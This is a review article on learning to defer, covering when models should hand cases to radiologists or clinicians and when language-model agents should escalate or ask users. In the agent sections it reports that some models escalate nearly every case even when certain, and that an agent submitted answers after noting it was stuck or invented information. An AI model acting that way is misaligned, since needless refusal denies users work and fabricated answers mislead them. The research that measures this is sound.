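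The softmax loss has a new problem here, because its estimates of the experts' accuracy depend on one another. If 70% of a set of X-rays are normal, and two radiologists read 80% and 60% of the set correctly, the weights 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 2.4. The ideal outputs are then 0.333 for deferring to the first radiologist and 0.25 for deferring to the second. The first radiologist's estimated accuracy is 0.333 divided by what remains after subtracting both "defer" outputs from 1, or 0.333/0.417 = 0.8. If the network slightly overrates the second radiologist, with an output of 0.30, the estimate for the first rises to 0.333/0.367, or 91%, although the first radiologist still reads 80% of the X-rays correctly.

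The one-vs-all loss estimates each expert's accuracy separately, so such errors don't spread. In a simulation with four experts, one always guessed while the other three improved from 20% to 95% accuracy on half the classes. The calibration error for the guessing expert rose almost in step with the others' accuracy under the softmax loss but stayed low under the one-vs-all loss. In another simulation, with between 4 and 20 identical experts, the average calibration error was about 2% for one-vs-all and 4.5% for softmax. Better calibration didn't always produce better decisions, since the softmax system was more accurate with 20 experts. But on skin lesions and galaxy photographs, with two to ten simulated experts, the softmax system was sometimes less accurate than the classifier alone, and the one-vs-all system never was.

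If asking people takes little time or money, the system can consult several about the same case. Verma and colleagues use conformal inference, a statistical method, to select a set of experts meant to include the best one at least 90% of the time. They tested it with ten simulated experts, only one or two of whom were reliable. A majority vote within the selected sets was right about 90% of the time, while a vote among the five top-ranked experts was right less than 80% of the time because the unreliable members could outvote the reliable ones.

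The rule of always choosing the highest q ignores how much each person can read. Suppose two X-rays are waiting and two radiologists, A and B, have time for one each. On the first X-ray, A has a 95% chance of being right and B has 90%. On the second, A has 90% and B has 60%. The rule gives both to A. If A reads the first, where A is more accurate, and B reads the second, the expected number of correct readings is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. If they swap, it is 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. When time is short, the system has to weigh how much accuracy it would lose by giving a case to someone else, so it needs good estimates of every q and can't rely only on knowing who is best at each case.

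### Experts who join later

A system trained on particular people has no estimate of q for a radiologist who fills in from a neighboring hospital. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) treats each expert as a random draw from a population with similar training. Before a shift, the new radiologist reads a small set of old cases with known diagnoses. A neural network uses the answers to summarize the radiologist's abilities, and the "defer" score depends on both this summary and the new image. In one version, old cases that resemble the new image count for more, so a generally weak reader can still receive the cases they are good at.

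A small simulation shows why a system should know how accurate each expert is. Three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and in one region of the data the two classes were evenly mixed, so the classifier could only guess. A rule fitted to the average expert treated all three alike, so it deferred too often to the worst and too seldom to the best. A rule that adapted to each expert never deferred to the worst one and deferred on the whole region to the best.

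Tailor and colleagues then trained systems on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions with ten simulated experts, and replaced five of the ten before testing. Each expert supplied 50 answered cases, or 140 for the skin lesions. The adaptive system's advantage over the average-expert rule grew as the experts' skills differed more. This suggests the benefit would be modest in a hospital whose radiologists all trained in much the same way. Ramgolam and colleagues built on this design. Half of their test experts were new to the system, and their results held for those experts too.

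When a new expert supplied no answers, the system kept nearly 99% of the cases. Tailor and colleagues call this safe, since the system has no information about the person. That seems doubtful in medicine, where a hospital would probably want an unfamiliar but qualified doctor to see the cases the model handles poorly. The system's summary of a person can also go out of date as they tire or their skills change.

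### Information missing from the model's input

A radiologist who has read the patient's notes can outperform even a perfectly trained model that receives only the X-ray. But the deferral rule also receives only the X-ray, so it can't identify the patients for whom the radiologist has useful extra information. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that such a rule can do no better than use the person's average accuracy over all cases that look alike.

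Suppose the model is right on 75% of a set of similar X-rays. Half of the patients have notes that contain a useful clue. The radiologist is right on 95% of those cases and 50% of the rest, an average of 72.5%. Without access to the notes, the best rule is for the model to keep every case, which gives 75% accuracy. A rule with access to the notes would hand over the half with clues and reach 85%. More records of the radiologist's answers would not close this gap, because the estimate of the radiologist's average is already correct.

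The same analysis suggests that to find exactly where a specialist beats the model, the deferral rule has to encode the specialist's knowledge in ever finer detail. If it encoded all of that knowledge, there might be no need to ask the specialist.

### Testing whether a person has such knowledge

Comparing a doctor's accuracy with an algorithm's doesn't reveal whether the doctor uses information that the record lacks. A doctor may notice something important about a patient and still do worse overall because they weigh the recorded facts inconsistently. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) therefore ask whether the doctor's decisions still predict outcomes among patients whose records are the same.

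A doctor sees two patients with identical records, admits one and sends the other home, and only the admitted patient turns out to have needed a hospital bed. If the doctor used only the record, the opposite choice was equally likely. One such pair proves little, but the probability of getting ten out of ten right by chance is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

The full test pairs the most similar patients and swaps the doctor's two decisions within each pair with a probability of one half. It then counts the errors in the shuffled data and repeats the procedure many times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all of the shuffled versions, the doctor is probably using information from outside the record. Few patients are identical, so the pairs match only approximately. Adding pairs makes the test more sensitive, but the extra pairs are less alike, so a doctor who is only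 responding to a recorded difference can appear to be using outside information.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding in the emergency department of a large academic hospital system. The record consisted of the nine inputs to a common risk score. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors' decisions, but the test gave strong evidence that those decisions contained information missing from the nine inputs.

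This is good evidence against replacing the doctors with the score, but it doesn't show that no algorithm could replace them. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) mentions anticoagulant drugs as something doctors may consider but the score leaves out. A hospital's computers may well list a patient's drugs, and a model given that list could use it. Alur and colleagues describe a positive result as a necessary condition for complementarity, but someone still has to find a way to use what the doctor knows.

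### Two confidence levels are not enough

An obvious way of using it is to ask the doctor and the model for a probability each and follow whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this can be less accurate than either of them alone, even if both are calibrated. Here is a case with 20 patients:

| Patients | Model's probability of illness | Doctor's probability of illness | Actually ill |
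|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 80% | 12 |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 2 |

The model gives 15 patients an 80% probability of being ill, and 12 of them are. It gives the other five a 40% probability, and two of them are ill. The model is therefore calibrated, and so is the doctor, whose figures are the same. If each calls a patient ill when the probability is above 50%, each is right for 15 of the 20 patients, or 75%. Following the more confident of the two gives the wrong answer for all six patients on whom they disagree and for the two at the bottom of the table, so accuracy falls to 60%. Averaging the probabilities produces the same answers.

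The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. If such a rule is never less accurate than the weaker participant, it must always follow the same participant, except when another participant gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. In the table, the model's 80% is right on average, but none of the patients it rates at 80% and the doctor rates at 40% are ill.

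Records of both sets of probabilities together with the outcomes would solve the problem. In this example, they would show that disagreement always meant a healthy patient and that two low probabilities always meant an ill one, so all 20 answers could be right. Learning to defer trains on such joint records, which pair the expert's answers with the correct ones. The theorem explains why the method needs these records and is not an objection to it. For a hospital without them, Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes.

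### When extra knowledge changes nothing

A person may know something the system doesn't, but that knowledge may still be useless for a particular decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) object in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that an audit like that of Alur and colleagues measures whether a person improves the prediction, but a hospital needs to know whether the person would change the treatment.

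Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease, and a radiologist's reading would change this to 45% or 15% with equal probability. If treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one untreated earns a reward of 1, and an error earns 0, treatment is the better choice above 50%. None of the three probabilities is that high, so the patient goes untreated whatever the radiologist reports. Consulting the radiologist improves the prediction but adds nothing to the expected reward, which is 0.7 without the reading and (0.55 + 0.85)/2 = 0.7 with it.

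Now suppose treating a sick patient is worth 5. Treatment has an expected reward of 5 times the probability of disease, and leaving the patient untreated has an expected reward of 1 minus that probability, so treatment is better when the probability is above 1/6. At 30% the hospital treats, for an expected reward of 1.5. If the reading raises the probability to 45%, it still treats, for 2.25. If the reading lowers the probability to 15%, treatment is worth 0.75 and no treatment 0.85, so the hospital does not treat. The average reward with the reading is (2.25 + 0.85)/2 = 1.55, so the consultation is worth only 0.05, even though the radiologist knows as much as before.

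Shah and colleagues call the missing quantity boundary regret, meaning the reward lost by sticking to the model's choice after hearing from the person. In this example, it is zero at 45% and 0.10 at 15%, with an average of 0.05. They proved that average boundary regret always equals the value of the consultation if the set of possible actions is finite. This is a form of a classical result about the value of information, and there is a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

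To see how far the two kinds of value differ in practice, Shah and colleagues took 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Five radiologists had read them for five conditions, giving 25 reader-task pairs. For each pair, they treated the majority view of the other four readers as the correct answer. Using about 350 X-rays per pair, they measured how much the reader's answer improved the model's prediction, estimated the boundary regret, and calculated the correlation between the two. They did this with three sets of rewards. The last column of the table covers the 10% of cases where the model and the reader disagreed most.

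| Treatment threshold | Average correlation | Pairs where consulting had any value | Strong disagreements with no effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +0.477 | 25 of 25 | 11.2% |
| 1/6 | −0.051 | 25 of 25 | 28.3% |
| 5/6 | −0.112 | 7 of 25 | 97.4% |

At a threshold of 5/6, where sparing a healthy patient is worth 5, the model rarely gives a probability high enough for a reader to change the decision. The −0.112 comes from only seven pairs, so its sign means little. Consulting had no estimated value in the other 18 pairs, which is a more convincing result. A larger analysis, with six versions of the model and eight readers, gave average correlations of +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056. The order is the same, but the near-zero result at 1/6 evidently depended on the model.

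The test also leaves out anything a reader knows from the patient's history, because it defines knowledge as agreement with colleagues looking at the same images. Its estimates depend on well-calibrated probabilities. In one simulation, Shah and colleagues multiplied or divided the model's odds by about 2.7, and roughly half of the consultations with no value then appeared to have some.

### Deciding what a busy person should read

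Boundary regret can also help when a radiologist has time for only some of the X-rays. On the same 25 pairs, Shah and colleagues compared ways of choosing in advance which 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of cases the radiologist should read. At 10% of cases and a threshold of 1/2, choosing by estimated boundary regret raised the average reward by 0.088, out of a possible 0.100. Choosing the cases closest to the treatment threshold raised it by 0.074. Choosing those where the reader would most improve the prediction raised it by 0.046, only a little more than the 0.039 from choosing at random.

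A learning-to-defer rule gained only 0.029 with a logistic model but 0.080 with a small decision tree, so most of its disadvantage came from the implementation. The training sets were also small, with 280 cases each. At a threshold of 1/6, closeness to the threshold worked almost as well as boundary regret, gaining 0.097 compared with 0.100. At 5/6, no method gained more than about 0.003, so the radiologist's time would have been better spent elsewhere.

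Getting the rewards right mattered more. Shah and colleagues chose cases as if all errors were equally bad, although a missed disease was really five times worse. With a 20% budget, the average reward was 0.89, compared with 0.96 when the ranking used the right rewards. The two selections had no cases in common. A hospital therefore has to decide how bad each error is before it can know which cases its radiologists should see. These budgets limit the total amount of reading, and dividing it among several radiologists would require the kind of comparison made for A and B above.

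### Asking for information instead of a decision

When a system defers, the person's answer replaces the model's, and whatever the model found in the image goes unused. Pugnana and colleagues show how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and two yes-or-no facts determine which is right. The model's input contains one of the facts, and the doctor knows the other. Each can narrow the diagnosis to two options but then has to guess, so each is right half the time. No rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%. If the doctor instead tells the model the missing fact, the system is always right.

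Learning to Ask trains two models. The standard model uses only the original input, and the enriched model also uses whatever the person supplies, such as a test result, a report or a degree of certainty. A selection rule determines which model handles each case. When the number of questions is limited, the best rule is to question the person in the cases where their input is expected to reduce the loss most. Learning to defer is the special case in which the enriched model repeats the person's answer.

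Pugnana and colleagues tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays. At least three physicians had checked each X-ray for four conditions, and the task was to say whether the patient was healthy. They simulated a doctor's verdict by including each finding with a probability equal to the share of physicians who had reported it. When the enriched model received only this verdict, it did no better than learning to defer. When it received the four shares themselves, it was up to about five percentage points more accurate.

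That result is less useful than it looks. The five-point gain came when the system asked about 90% of the X-rays, and the system only beat both the doctor and the model working alone when it asked about at least 95%. The four shares also combine several physicians' opinions, while the deferral system had one simulated verdict, so part of the gain may come simply from having more opinions.

How the models were trained also affected how much the system relied on people. Training the enriched model first made the system rely on it too heavily, and the standard model performed worse. Adding a small penalty for each question during training raised accuracy by up to 16 points when the system could ask about only 10% of the cases. Training everything together avoided most of the problem.

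Learning to Ask leaves the final decision with a model, so it would not satisfy the British requirement that a person sign each radiology report. It also needs training data containing the kind of input the person will later provide, which may be harder to collect than plain diagnoses. The system learns when to ask, but its designers fix the form of the question in advance, and Pugnana and colleagues leave open how it could learn what to ask for.

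## Do language models know when to ask a person?

A classifier that reads X-rays chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses, and its designers can count how often it is right. A language-model agent asked to write a database query or repair a program can produce any of countless answers. It also works in many steps, so the reason to stop may only appear halfway through. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The company's software flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit, and the agent doesn't know the limit. It may be able to find it in the company's expense policy. In other cases, the agent doesn't know what the user wants, and it can't find that out by searching.

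Asking users what they meant changes the comparison between p, the chance that the model is right, and q, the chance that the person is right. A radiologist can misread an X-ray, but a user who says which of two reports they meant is nearly always right. When q is close to 1, Chow's threshold rule is adequate again, and the difficult part is estimating p for an open-ended task.

### Confidence and willingness to act

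An agent may act too readily because it overestimates its accuracy or because it gives too little weight to errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, designed an experiment to separate these two causes. They gave eight language models cases with known outcomes, mostly decisions that people had made: whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. Each model predicted the outcome and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

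In the main condition, the prompt also included the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for cases of that kind, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. Since every model received this figure, differences in how often they escalated mostly reflect different thresholds for acting.

For each model, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to the escalation rate at different levels of accuracy and found where it crossed 50%. Above this implicit threshold, the model usually acts. Chow's rule sets the threshold at 1 − c_h/c_w, so each threshold implies that an error is 1/(1 − threshold) times as bad as a handover. The last column of the table gives this ratio.

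| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in handovers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right, which no cost ratio can justify. Size did not predict the threshold either. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but the larger OpenAI model escalated less readily. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the exact numbers are dated, but an operator would still have to measure the threshold of whichever model they use.

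To measure confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and compared how often a model escalated with how often it did so when given a figure. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a figure and 30% when the prompt gives an accuracy of 85%, its implied estimate of its own accuracy is 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of loans and overestimated it by 27 on one group of comments. The method infers confidence from behaviour, so any other effect of removing the figure would look like a change in confidence.

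Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. A model that applies a threshold of 75% but overestimates its accuracy by 10 points will act whenever its true chance of being right is above 65%.

The models behaved differently on a fifth dataset, which asked whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Qwen3.5-9B, which usually acts when it is at least 56% likely to be right, escalated 68% of these dilemmas, although it predicted people's choices with 61% accuracy. The other five models escalated at least 84%, and removing the accuracy figure made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju believe the models recognise that such dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. The escalations could also come from a general reluctance to give moral verdicts, which a model might pick up in training without learning which decisions belong to people.

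### Teaching the cost rule

An operator can state in the prompt how much worse a wrong answer is than escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for acting. They then counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating. They also tested the effect of more reasoning before the decision.

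| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first and third rows are a slightly unfair test, because a model that isn't given the cost ratio cannot determine that 75% is the right threshold. Stating the costs helped Qwen only when it could also reason about them. The reasoning runs used 50 scenarios per condition, versus 250 for the others, so the exact gains are uncertain.

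Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that show how to read the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The model then made the right choice in nearly every test, including every test on film ratings, which were not in its training data.

But the model was applying a formula to a number in the prompt. Without that number, it made up an estimate, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly, so its accuracy fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested. Even 84% overstates the model's ability. The tests used cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50, which correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%. Any estimate between 75% and 85% leads to the same decision at every ratio except possibly 4, where the threshold is at the edge of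 that range. At that ratio, only 48–68% of decisions were right.

So training can teach a model the cost rule fairly easily, but the model still needs a good estimate of p for each task. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests agents on several benchmarks, found that newer models are noticeably better calibrated, but that their ability to distinguish the tasks they will solve from those they won't has improved on only some benchmarks. Good calibration is of little help without that ability, as with the model that gives every patient the same 80% chance of a normal X-ray.

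### Finding out what is missing

In those experiments, the prompt required the model to decide after every prediction whether to escalate. In practice, an agent has to notice for itself that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, built a test of this ability in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*. They took 150 software-repair tasks and 150 database questions that leading models could mostly solve and introduced 1,131 gaps, three to five per task.

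About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as the cutoff for a "quick" pit stop in a question about how many there were. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which different users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or by searching the files.

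The agent can ask a simulated person questions. A second language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the missing information if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Most gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had the question without access to the database.

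The score for asking, Ask-F1, combines two rates. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that it resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8/0.88, or 14.5%, compared with an ordinary average of 44%. An agent that finds the same four gaps with five questions has an Ask-F1 of 80%.

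The table compares the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first when it was given all the missing information and then when it had to ask for it.

| Model | Database: full information | Database: must ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: full information | Software: must ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
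| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The test is strict because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four only 14% of the time, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to its actual 39% on the database tasks. A query with three of its four ambiguities settled might be more useful to a user than one with none settled, but both count as failures.

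The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, far fewer than the number of gaps, but more than half of their questions were relevant. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, and only 36% were relevant. Claude sometimes submitted an answer after writing in its reasoning that it was stuck. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench* that this happened in 45% of its "alignment failures", where an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information, but that figure comes from 20 failures in runs where Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the figure was 40%, or 8 of 20 failures, which is too few to establish a trait of the model.

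### Newer models and different instructions

Later models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, solving 79.7% of tasks, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The April models solved between 77% and 87% when they had full information, averaged over the two kinds of task, so the best models now do about as well when they have to ask for information as some of the April models did when they had it all from the start.

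Some of this improvement may come from changes to the test. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper's combined results. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could also have trained on them or similar ones. Still, Claude Fable 5.2 solves twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard, and the paper's conclusion that no leading model can judge when to ask is out of date for this kind of task.

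The software around the model also matters. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding products, whose built-in instructions sometimes discourage questions once the agent has begun writing code. OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of the tasks with its default settings. When the researchers added a separate tool for asking questions and told Codex that it must ask or fail, it solved 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The best instructions for Anthropic's Claude Code raised its result only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code, its usual reason for not asking.

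A jump from 7% to 53% without retraining suggests that Codex's model could already recognise many of the gaps, but its default instructions kept it from asking. However, every task in the benchmark has at least three gaps, so an instruction to always ask can only help there. The same instruction could waste a lot of a user's time on tasks that are already clear.

A question is only worth asking if the answer could change what the agent does. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different needs. When GPT-6 Astra could choose whether to ask, it asked at least one question in 38% of 296 cases. When the researchers forced it to ask in every case, its average completion score went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be due to chance, and the average number of steps rose by a third. By contrast, *DSABench* (2026) includes tasks where the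 right database depends on what the user meant. On those tasks, a single question raised the share of cases in which agents identified exactly the right sources from 18–20% to 58–61%.

### Training a model to ask

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes capable models' failure to ask for clarification to their training, which mostly teaches them to answer questions and gives them little guidance on when they need more information. Common benchmarks add to the problem because they score a lucky guess as highly as an answer reached by asking the user.

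Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Each question that targets a gap adds 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracts 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also receives a reward equal to the share of gaps it has found. In the earlier example, finding four of five gaps with 50 questions gives a total of 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6, while finding the same four with five questions gives 1.9.

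These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it asks. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one scores 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding one is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%, which is a rather low threshold. An operator whose users are busy would need a larger penalty for irrelevant questions.

Elfeki and colleagues trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of either kind. They report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and by 17 on software tasks. Both versions also solved a larger share of tasks, although they were not rewarded for solving them. Each version improved on the kind of task it had not trained on too, but by less.

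Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it cannot resolve on its own. The transfer supports this. So does the rise in precision, because a model that had only learned to ask more would probably have asked more irrelevant questions. But both kinds of task came from the same project and had the same three types of gap, and none of the tasks were complete. A better test would mix complete and incomplete tasks from an unrelated field. A legal benchmark may soon provide a comparison. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law that test whether models recognise when they lack the facts for a conclusion.

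The HiL-Bench reward depends on a list of planted gaps, which ordinary training data do not have. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) proposes a reward that needs only the correct final answer and a simulated user who knows what the request meant. A fixed reference model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward for the question is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reply changes nothing, the reward is zero. A separate part of the reward covers the choice between asking and answering. This approach comes closer to measuring the value of a question, but it still requires a correct answer, which may not exist when the user has not decided what they want.

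### Handing over in the middle of a task

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that methods based on a confidence threshold treat information as equally useful at any point in a task. But an answer that arrives after the agent has built on a wrong assumption may force it to start again, and an agent that stops too early may hand over a task it would have solved.

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) treats the decision to ask a person as a problem of optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics about when to stop collecting evidence and act. After every step, the system updates its estimate of p, the probability that the model will solve the task. It uses signs such as how evenly the model's probabilities are spread over possible next words, and how common each sign is can be estimated from records of past attempts. Suppose the model solves 60% of tasks, so the odds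 of success start at 1.5 to 1. If a step produces a sign that is twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, the odds halve to 0.75 and p falls to 43%. A second such step lowers p to 27%.

In Shaikh's system, the task goes to a larger model instead of a person, but the mathematics would be the same for either. The simplest rule compares handing over now with finishing the task alone. The system should hand over when

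p < q − c_h/c_w + (cost of the remaining steps)/c_w.

This is the rule for fallible experts with one extra term, because handing over avoids the penalty for the remaining steps. If the larger model is right 90% of the time and the penalty for a handover is 0.15 times that for an error, the threshold at the last step is 75%. With 39 steps left, each with a penalty 0.002 times that for an error, the threshold is 82.8%.

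The simple rule hands tasks over too early because it doesn't account for the evidence that the next step will provide. Shaikh calculates the best threshold for each step by working backwards from the last one. In a simulation with these costs, the threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, when it jumped to 75%. With these thresholds, the system handed over 40% of tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 68% and 93.4% under the simple rule.

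Both rules depend on good estimates of p. Shaikh proved that at the simple rule's threshold, the average loss from bad estimates is at most the penalty for a mistake multiplied by the average error in p. In another simulation, 30% of the attempts that would fail produced the same signs as successful ones. Handovers fell from 47% to 37% even though the system needed more help, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

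The only test on real models was narrow, covering 257 short programming tasks with one pair of older Qwen models and a single random seed. It used the same threshold at every step, so it did not test the backward calculation. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. Handing 37% of the tasks to the larger model partway through raised accuracy to 74.7%, and the two models together generated slightly less text than the smaller model alone. Deciding only after the smaller model had finished gave about the same accuracy but took 41% more text than the smaller model alone.

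Early in an attempt, the estimate of p separated future successes from failures no better than chance. By the end, a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure 76% of the time. The larger model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one got wrong, so no deferral rule could have achieved a success rate above 83.3%.

The savings would probably matter less if a person took over, because a few minutes of someone's time usually costs more than the text an agent would generate by finishing. Stopping early would still matter if the next step were hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting files. The method predicts whether an attempt will fail, but it does not identify what is missing. An agent that confidently assumes a "quick" pit stop means under three seconds might show none of the signs that Shaikh's system uses to predict failure.

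### What developers do

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing pausing rather than assuming. Anthropic also trains Claude on the document that sets out its intended character, in which the company favours raising concerns or asking for clarification over acting on assumptions. According to Anthropic, the hard part is teaching the model which gaps it can fill by research and which are questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle.

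As evidence of the training's effect, Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This is the pattern one would hope for, but it doesn't show that Claude pauses at the right moments, and Anthropic gives no comparison with a model that lacks the training. Claude Code's low scores in May suggest that it was still missing many gaps then, at least with its default instructions.

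Anthropic's products also have rules that do not depend on the model's judgment. A user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Such a rule can protect decisions that belong to a person however accurate the model is. Users start to ignore repeated requests for approval during long tasks, so Claude Code can present its whole plan for review before it begins. But the agent can only raise the gaps it has found by then, so it still has to recognise those that appear later.

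## Does handing uncertain cases to clinicians improve diagnosis?

Four kinds of study address this question, and they differ in how closely they resemble real care. In a simulation, researchers take old images for which a doctor's answer and the correct diagnosis are on record, and work out what a deferral rule would have decided. They can compare many rules on the same patients, but must assume that doctors who receive only the doubtful cases would answer as they did before. In a reader study, doctors use the system on test cases, so researchers can observe how they respond to it, although no patient's care depends on their answers. Deployment studies follow real patients, but doctors or hospitals often choose when to use the AI, so the patients with and without it may differ in other ways. Randomised trials avoid this problem by deciding at random when the AI is used.

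### Lung-injury X-rays

In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) simulated several ways of dividing work between physicians and a model that detects signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome. This lung injury kills about 40% of the people who develop it, and doctors often miss it. The test set had 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients at one hospital. Nine physicians had each read at least 123 of the X-rays and recorded their confidence in each reading. The majority view of the other readers served as the correct answer. The model's result counted as uncertain when its estimated probability of lung injury was between about 36% and 64%.

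| Strategy | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Physician readings per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 0.808 | 0.767–0.850 | 100 |
| Physician first, model if the physician is uncertain | 0.824 | 0.781–0.862 | 100 |
| Model alone | 0.847 | 0.806–0.887 | 0 |
| Model first, physician if the model is uncertain | 0.869 | 0.835–0.903 | 21 |
| Weighted average of both | 0.871 | 0.836–0.905 | 100 |
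| Second physician if the first disagrees with the model | 0.871 | 0.832–0.909 | 123 |

The gain from deferral comes from the 20.8% of X-rays on which the model was uncertain. Physicians were right on 69.8% of these and the model on 59.6%. Handing them over should raise accuracy by 0.208 × (0.698 − 0.596) = 0.021, which is almost exactly the difference between 0.847 and 0.869. The gap was larger on the X-rays where physicians were uncertain, with the model right on 79.4% and physicians on 62.6%. But physicians reported uncertainty on only 5.6% of X-rays, so starting with the physician raised accuracy less. A few physicians whose confidence had little to do with their accuracy seem to account for much of this.

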